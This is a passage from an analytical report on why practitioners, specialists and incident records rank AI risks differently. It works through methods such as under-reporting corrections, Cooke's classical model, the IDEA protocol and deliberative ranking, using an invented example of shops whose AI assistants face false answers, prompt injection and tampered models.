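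Records can reveal problems that experts overlook. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. But more contact with incident reports doesn't always make people more worried. *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture* studied operating theatre staff at six Norwegian hospitals. Those with leadership responsibilities were more than twice as likely to report adverse events, yet unit leaders and administrators gave the highest ratings on 12 of 13 measures of safety culture.

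People can also misread the records they have. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's *The Denominator Blindness Effect* reports an experiment in which 422 American adults took account of how many accidents a firm had but ignored the scale of its operations. The same mistake with AI could reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent causes 20 incidents in 10 million tasks and another causes five in 100,000. The second agent has caused fewer incidents but is 25 times as likely to cause one on any given task. Two groups with the same incident log could therefore disagree about which agent is riskier if only one group knew how much each agent was used.

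### Different questions and definitions

Salience, incentives, exposure and access to records could each lead people to answer the same question differently. Often they are also answering different questions. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic (1999) argues that how options rank depends on how risk is defined, which makes defining risk "an exercise in power".

If a gap arises because two groups were asked different questions, it should also appear when one group answers both. On the panel of 272 AI specialists, overreliance ranked 12 places higher for concern than for severity. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that the top-ranked failures at the UK radiotherapy centre also changed when the researchers used a different ranking method.

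In the English hospitals, people used "severity" to mean different things. Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' severity scores with those of staff who had reported similar incidents. The teams mostly gave scores from 5 to 7 out of 10, while the staff recorded only "no harm" or "minor harm". The researchers suggest that the teams were imagining the worst that could happen to a patient, whereas the staff had seen what did happen. Both could be right about the same failure. A specialist who warns of what an AI agent could do and an engineer who reports what it has done so far may disagree in the same way.

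Groups that seemed far apart should also move closer when they answer the same question. Security staff did move closer to AI security specialists when O'Reilly asked them specifically about agents. But superforecasters and AI experts remained far apart when they answered identical questions about catastrophe.

### The seven cases compared

Most of the AI evidence is observational. Security engineers and AI safety researchers were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and they usually differ in employer, daily work, colleagues and access to records at the same time. Field randomly assigned short texts about AI risk, but had too few readers to detect a small effect. The causes are therefore much harder to separate in AI than in the hospital survey, where some managers had kept their old work and others had given it up.

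In the table, "supported" means evidence from the case itself favours the cause. "Possible" means the cause fits but nobody has tested it properly, and "contradicted" means the evidence counts against it as the main cause. The chance column refers to the largest gap in each case.

| Case | Salience | Incentives | Exposure | Access to records | Different questions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
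| OWASP's vote and incident data | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Supported | Contradicted |
| Security staff and AI security specialists | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Supported | Contradicted |
| ECRI and clinicians | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Supported | Possible |
| Machine learning researchers and safety specialists | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Supported | Contradicted |
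| Severity and concern on the panel of 272 | Possible | Contradicted | Possible | Contradicted | Supported | Possible |
| Superforecasters and AI experts | Possible | Possible | Possible | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| AI company insiders and outsiders | Possible | Possible | Possible | Supported | Possible | Possible |

Differences in the survey questions are the best-supported cause of the gaps, partly because they are the easiest to check. This only requires comparing the questionnaires, while measuring exposure or incentives requires facts about each respondent that surveys rarely collect. The many entries marked "possible" mostly reflect this lack of testing. The hospital and toxicology studies make exposure and incentives plausible causes in AI, but can't show how large their effects are in that field.

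Largely the same people on the panel of 272 gave both rankings, so differences in employers or access to records can hardly explain why the rankings differed. Salience, which Saeri and colleagues suggested, remains a possible explanation.

The best support for access to records as a cause of the gaps comes from comparing insiders with outsiders. Anthropic revised its account of what caused its security incidents after studying them further, and outsiders could not have made that correction themselves. But nobody asked both groups to rank the same risks before and after the disclosures, so the effect on rankings is an inference.

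The disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts is the hardest to explain. They answered the same questions, and the gap was probably too wide to be chance. Weeks of shared study barely moved the estimates in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, so access to published evidence can't have been the main cause either. Incentives and social circles may have contributed, and so may expectations about how quickly the world will change, which the table leaves out. On that question, the sceptics and the concerned group in the same project were about four centuries apart. People who differ that much could reasonably draw different conclusions about this century from the same incident report.

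## How to combine practitioner votes, specialist estimates and incident data

A company needs a single ranking of risks to decide how to spend its budget, but no standard method exists for combining practitioner votes, specialist estimates and incident data into one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that combining test results, incident reports and expert judgement in a principled way remains an open problem. Other fields have used several methods for decades, and the easiest way to see their weaknesses is to apply each one to the same figures.

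Suppose 1,000 online shops belong to a trade association, and each runs an AI assistant that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. The association asks practitioners at the shops which hazard worries them most. It asks specialists how often each hazard causes a loss and how much that loss costs, and it counts last year's incident reports in a shared database. All the figures are invented.

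| Hazard | Practitioners' votes | Specialists: losses per shop per year | Specialists: cost of each | Incidents recorded at all 1,000 shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers that cost the shop money | 50% | 2 | $5,000 | 400 |
| Prompt injection | 40% | 0.4 | $100,000 | 20 |
| Tampered model (someone hides a back door in the model before the shops receive it) | 10% | 0.005 (once in 200 years) | $10 million | 0 |

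The quickest method is to convert each source into shares of 100 and average them with fixed weights. The votes are already shares. The specialists expect losses of $10,000 from false answers, $40,000 from prompt injection and $50,000 from the tampered model, so their shares are 10, 40 and 50. The incident shares, in the same order, are about 95, 5 and 0. With equal weights, false answers score 52, prompt injection 28 and the tampered model 20. If the specialists get 70 per cent of the weight and the other two sources 15 per cent each, the order reverses, with the tampered model on 37, prompt injection on 35 and false answers on 29.

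Neither ranking means much, because the calculation adds practitioners' votes about what worries them to dollars of expected loss and numbers of reports, and changing the weights can't fix that.

### Asking everyone the same question

The association should first decide what it wants to know, then ask everyone the same question. For a decision about next year's spending, it could ask, "With your present defences, how many times in the next 12 months will this hazard cost a typical member shop money?" It should also define what counts as an incident, because people may disagree about whether to include an attack that fools the assistant but gains the attacker nothing.

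Practitioners who answer this question might expect three costly false answers per shop, 0.1 successful prompt injections and a 0.05 per cent chance of a tampered model. If they accept the specialists' cost figures, their expected losses are $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000. These can go in the same table as the specialists' figures.

### Correcting the incident counts

The database lists 20 prompt injections. If shops report 10 per cent of successful attacks, there were about 200 successes. If defences block 90 per cent of attempts, those 200 are the remaining 10 per cent of about 2,000 attempts:

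successes = recorded incidents ÷ share of successes reported = 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200

attempts = successes ÷ share of attempts that succeed = 200 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000

That is 0.2 successes per shop, or $20,000 a year. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar breakdown in FAIR, a method for quantifying cybersecurity risk that separates how often someone attacks, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs.

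The same correction applies to false answers. If shops report 20 per cent of the costly ones, the 400 records represent 2,000 costly answers, or two per shop, at a cost of $10,000 a year. If staff catch half of all false answers before they do harm, the assistants produced 4,000 false answers in total.

The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed reporting rate. If shops report 5 per cent of successful injections, 20 reports mean there were 400, and if they report 20 per cent, there were 100. That fourfold range is wider than the uncertainty from chance, since a count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 12 to 31.

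Reporting rates can be very low even when no single step fails badly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If each filter lets through 70 per cent of cases, only 12 per cent reach the database.

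The association could measure its own reporting rate by auditing 30 shops. If the auditors found 50 successful injections in the logs and refund accounts, and five were in the database, the rate would be 10 per cent. Borrowing a rate from elsewhere is riskier because AI incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Rates also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage.

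Estimating the share of attempts that defences block requires near-miss logs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that aviation has a mature system for collecting them, whereas healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised ones.

No correction for under-reporting works for the tampered model, because zero divided by any reporting rate is still zero. But the lack of reports does set a rough upper limit. If shops would have reported half of all such cases, a year without a report from 1,000 shops makes a yearly rate above about 0.6 per cent unlikely. The specialists' 0.5 per cent is just below that limit, and the practitioners' 0.05 per cent is well below it. The limit assumes that shops are independent. If they all bought the same model from one supplier, the 1,000 shops would be closer to a single observation, and the limit would be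 almost useless.

### Risk with defences and without them

We can use the corrected figures to answer two budget questions. The tampered model has no record to correct, so we use the specialists' estimate for it in the table and assume the shops have no defence against it yet.

| Hazard | Expected yearly loss per shop with present defences | Expected yearly loss if the shop dropped them |
|---|---|---|
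| False answers | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Prompt injection | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Tampered model | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a shop thinking of cancelling its protection against prompt injection. The protection saves about $180,000 a year, so it is worth keeping if it costs less than that. The true saving may be larger, because attackers would probably try more often if their attacks began to work.

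A shop deciding how to spend an extra $15,000 needs the middle column. If it spent the money on a second filter that stopped half of the remaining prompt injections, it would save only $10,000. The filter would therefore be a poor purchase, even though prompt injection is by far the largest danger without defences.

### Fixed weights

With every estimate in dollars per shop per year, averaging makes more sense.

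| Hazard | Practitioners | Specialists | Corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | $15,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Prompt injection | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Tampered model | $5,000 | $50,000 | No usable estimate |

Anyone who fixes the weights in advance assumes they know how reliable each source is, and usually that it is equally reliable for every hazard. Since nobody knows this, the association should try several sets of weights and see which hazards change rank. For the tampered model, the next table divides the incident records' weight between the other two sources in proportion to their existing weights.

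| Weights (practitioners / specialists / records) | False answers | Prompt injection | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $11,700 | $23,300 | $27,500 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | $13,000 | $18,000 | $16,250 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | $11,000 | $30,000 | $38,750 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | $11,000 | $22,000 | $27,500 |

False answers come third every time. They would rise to second only if practitioners had more than about 68 per cent of the weight, with the rest split evenly, and would overtake prompt injection only above 80 per cent. OWASP gave its voters 75 per cent, so false answers could realistically come second. The order of the top two is much less secure, because it changes once practitioners have more than 50 per cent, with the rest still split evenly.

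The treatment of the empty cell also affects the ranking. If an analyst had entered zero for the tampered model's records, its equal-weight average would have been $18,300, behind prompt injection. A spreadsheet that treats blanks as zeros could produce the same result without anyone noticing.

The type of average also affects the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with the numbers 0.01 and 0.99, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, a geometric mean of about 0.1 and a harmonic mean of about 0.02. In the shops' example, with equal weights, the tampered model ranks first by arithmetic mean ($27,500), second by geometric mean ($15,800) and third by harmonic mean ($9,100).

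The arithmetic mean is the easiest to defend for a budget. If a shop thinks each source is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is its expected loss. However, one very high estimate can dominate the result.

### Weights earned on test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model weights each person's estimates by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the people answering do not. The association could ask how many mistaken refunds its members logged in March, or what share of 500 planted injections a filter stopped.

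Each person gives three numbers per question, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 5 per cent chance of being above the highest. If a well-calibrated person answers 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below their lowest number, nine between the lowest and middle numbers, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest.

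To score a person's calibration, the analyst calculates

T = 2 × the sum, over the four ranges, of observed × ln(observed ÷ expected)

and compares T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. Here are two invented people:

| | Bottom range | Lower middle | Upper middle | Top range | T | Calibration score |
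|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | |
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

Ben is overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have held 90 per cent of them.

Someone could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so each person also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. A person's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The calibration score has far more influence on the weight. Ben's narrow ranges might double his information score, but his calibration score is about 7,000 times lower than Ana's.

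A few people can therefore end up with nearly all the weight, and they may not be the most senior. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions before estimating patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Two surgical residents (doctors still in training) earned 93 per cent of the weight, and the weighted risk estimate was lower than the simple average in every case. Practitioners in non-scientific jobs can earn weight too. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* scored 27 teachers this way in a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools. The association could do the same for AI risks, scoring people as individuals instead of arguing about whether practitioners or specialists deserve more trust.

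Colson and Cooke tested whether earned weights beat equal ones in 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80 per cent of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Earned weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. But the advantage came from narrower ranges. On the remaining questions, earned weights had twice the information score of equal weights, but their average calibration score was about a quarter lower. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence could therefore prefer equal weights.

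Earlier tests were less favourable to earned weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen, who left out one question at a time, found that earned weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. They reply that his procedure is biased, because leaving out a question that someone answered badly raises that person's weight just when that question is used as the test.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also criticizes early comparisons for using the same questions and the same score both to set the weights and to judge the outcome. Colson and Cooke, one of whom invented the method, used different questions for the two steps but kept the same score. They also cite an analysis with another measure, in which the weighted pool's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. Those predictions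 reused questions from a few dozen studies in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

Calibration is also harder to score with test questions about AI, because their answers often share a cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual score assumes independent questions, so a well-calibrated person can look badly calibrated if one surprise pushes many answers in the same direction. In simulations, the score wrongly rejected up to 68 per cent of calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 per cent. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Twenty questions about AI progress might provide even less, since a single unexpected jump in ability could affect all the answers.

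The association's practitioners would probably do well on questions about recent logs, because they read logs every day. Suppose this gave them 90 per cent of the weight and the specialists 10 per cent. Leaving the records aside, the pooled loss would be $14,500 for false answers, $13,000 for prompt injection and $9,500 for the tampered model, which would fall from first place to last. But none of the test questions concerned tampering, which has never appeared in the logs, so the practitioners' weight would be based on how well they judged other kinds of event.

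Test questions are most useful when panel members vary widely in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but fragile when the panel included unreliable ones. An association that lets anyone sign up therefore has more reason to test its panel than one that has carefully chosen ten people.

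### Exchanging estimates and reasons

A Delphi study, like the one with 272 AI specialists, is meant to improve the estimates before anyone combines them. One modern version is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). For each question, participants give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They discuss the first round of answers, then revise their own in private. The analyst averages the final answers, so participants don't have to agree.

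Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method's accuracy in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* by asking 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. Of the 44 people who revised a best guess after discussion, 36 became more accurate. The gains were modest, and some may have come from simply thinking again, since there was no group without a discussion to compare against. In the second round, the averaged estimates of six of the eight groups were more accurate than those of three quarters of the individuals.

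In that study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and colleagues had not recommended the most accurate people. An association that chooses its panel by reputation could easily leave out its best forecasters.

Discussion helps most when people have understood a question differently. In the shops' example, specialists may have counted every injection that fools the assistant, while practitioners counted only those that somebody noticed. After discussing this, the specialists might cut their estimate from 0.4 to 0.25 a year and the practitioners might raise theirs from 0.1 to 0.15. The expected losses based on these estimates would then be $25,000 and $15,000 a year, compared with $20,000 based on the corrected records.

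For the tampered model, both groups might keep their original figures. Sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe barely changed their views after weeks of discussion, so the association shouldn't expect discussion to resolve every disagreement. It also shouldn't treat agreement as proof, because people may converge on whichever view a confident member argues best. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with that member, but doesn't help if the best-argued view is wrong.

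The method also takes a lot of work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much language models add to particular risks. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), describes a single ransomware scenario that needs 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. To save time, researchers have tried using language models as simulated panel members, as in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the same type of system both estimates the risk and creates it.

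### Deliberative ranking

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University for ranking risks that differ too much to measure in the same unit. Experts define the hazards, choose the attributes that matter and describe each hazard on a standard summary sheet. Other people then rank the hazards.

Participants first read the sheets and rank the hazards by overall impression. They then say how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers calculate the ranking those answers imply. Anyone whose two rankings differ has to think about why. The group discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking. Finally, each person ranks the hazards again in private and can depart from the group's ranking.

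For the shops, specialists and analysts would write the sheets, using the corrected counts. A sheet might give the expected yearly loss, the worst plausible loss, who bears the harm, whether the shop could reverse it and how uncertain the figures are. Practitioners would then rank the risks, perhaps alongside managers and customers. Some might rank false answers higher because the customers who lose money often never find out, which the dollar figures don't reflect.

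In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues had 218 risk managers use the method to rank health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. The managers' rankings by overall impression matched fairly well with rankings based on the risks' attributes. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Agreement was lower for a set of high-variance risks, so the method may not settle where the tampered model should rank. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared a deliberative ranking of homeland security risks with a national survey and found the deliberative ranking better informed, with less evidence of bias.

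None of this shows that the rankings are correct. Agreement and satisfaction are easier to measure than accuracy, and whoever writes the sheets has a lot of influence. If the sheet on the tampered model gave only the specialists' estimate of 0.5 per cent, nobody would learn that practitioners gave a figure a tenth as high. The method also only ranks hazards, so a shop wouldn't know whether one deserves twice as much money as the next or 20 times as much. Since a session takes most of a day and can cover only about ten hazards, someone has to draw up a shortlist first.

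### Keeping the columns separate

The association could also publish the three estimates side by side and investigate any large gap between them. It should choose the threshold before it sees the figures, for example a threefold difference. After the discussion in the shops' example, the columns would be:

| Hazard | Practitioners | Specialists | Corrected records | Highest ÷ lowest | Source to lead |
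|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | $15,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.5 | Records |
| Prompt injection | $15,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | 1.7 | Specialists, checked against practitioners' logs |
| Tampered model | $5,000 | $50,000 | None | 10 | Specialists |

Only the tampered model passes the threshold. An equal average would put its expected loss at $27,500, which neither group believes. Suppose an audit of the supplier would cost each shop $15,000 and halve the risk. The audit would reduce the expected loss by $25,000 a year if the specialists are right, but by only $2,500 if the practitioners are. Whether it is worth buying therefore depends on which group is right, and the average hides that disagreement.

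The association should therefore ask both groups what they assumed. Practitioners may think the supplier checks every model file before release, while specialists may know of a way around such checks. With the supplier's permission, a security tester could make a harmless change to a copy of the model and see whether anyone notices. This test would probably cost far less than 1,000 audits, and the result should change at least one of the two estimates.

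Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for using several risk models at once. Agreement between models built on different assumptions raises confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. They add that models can produce very different damage estimates and still agree on which precaution is worth most, which may be enough to make a decision.

The hazard determines which source should get the most weight. Incident data is best for frequent, visible harms, such as false answers, because with hundreds of recorded cases there is little need to rely on impressions. An audit of the reporting rate can correct most of the data's flaws.

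Practitioners' input should carry the most weight on workarounds and near misses. Staff at one shop might share an administrator's password with the assistant so that it can approve refunds without waiting for a manager. Outside specialists wouldn't know about this, and it wouldn't appear in any database until something went wrong. It also isn't among the three hazards in the example, so a practitioner survey needs a blank space for adding hazards.

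Specialists usually have the best evidence on harms that are rare, new or adversarial, because they can test attacks that nobody has tried yet and work out how attackers would respond to a new defence. Their estimates of how often harms occur deserve less trust.

The main weakness of separate columns is that somebody still has to decide which figure to use. A manager who dislikes spending money can pick the lowest, so the association should require anyone who departs from the leading source to explain why in writing. Similar figures can also mislead, because specialists may have read the incident database before giving their estimates. In that case, two matching columns contain little more evidence than one.

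### Catastrophes, gaming and value judgements

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real ones, and few such questions exist for catastrophes. Accuracy in forecasting tournaments has not yet settled whose estimates of AI catastrophe to trust. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. For an AI-assisted cyberattack, researchers can run a trial in which some novices get help from an AI model and others do not, then compare the difference between the groups with the experts' estimates. But if a disaster depends on five steps and researchers can test only two, experts still have to judge the other three.

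People can also manipulate the result once they know how it will affect them. Suppose ten specialists all put the yearly chance of a tampered model at 0.5 per cent. If one of them sells model audits and answers 50 per cent instead, the average rises to 5.45 per cent and the expected loss goes from $50,000 to $545,000. The median stays at 0.5 per cent, so it is harder to manipulate, but it would also stay there if the one specialist with a high estimate had found a real back door. Asking specialists for written reasons helps to tell these cases apart.

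Fixed weights can also be abused, because a manager who sees the estimates first can choose weights that produce the ranking they want. Publishing the weights before collecting the estimates prevents this. Test questions discourage exaggeration only if people can't look up the answers, and only on subjects where someone will eventually check.

A single list also contains value judgements that data can't settle. Expected loss treats a $10 million loss once in 200 years as equal to a $50,000 loss every year. A large chain might accept that, but the first $10 million loss would bankrupt a shop with $2 million in reserves. That shop could sensibly rank the tampered model first even at the practitioners' much lower estimate. Expected loss also counts only what the shop pays. If false answers cost customers another $30,000 a year per shop, counting their losses equally would raise the total for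 false answers from about $12,000 to $42,000. False answers would then rank first, although they came third under every set of weights in the table.
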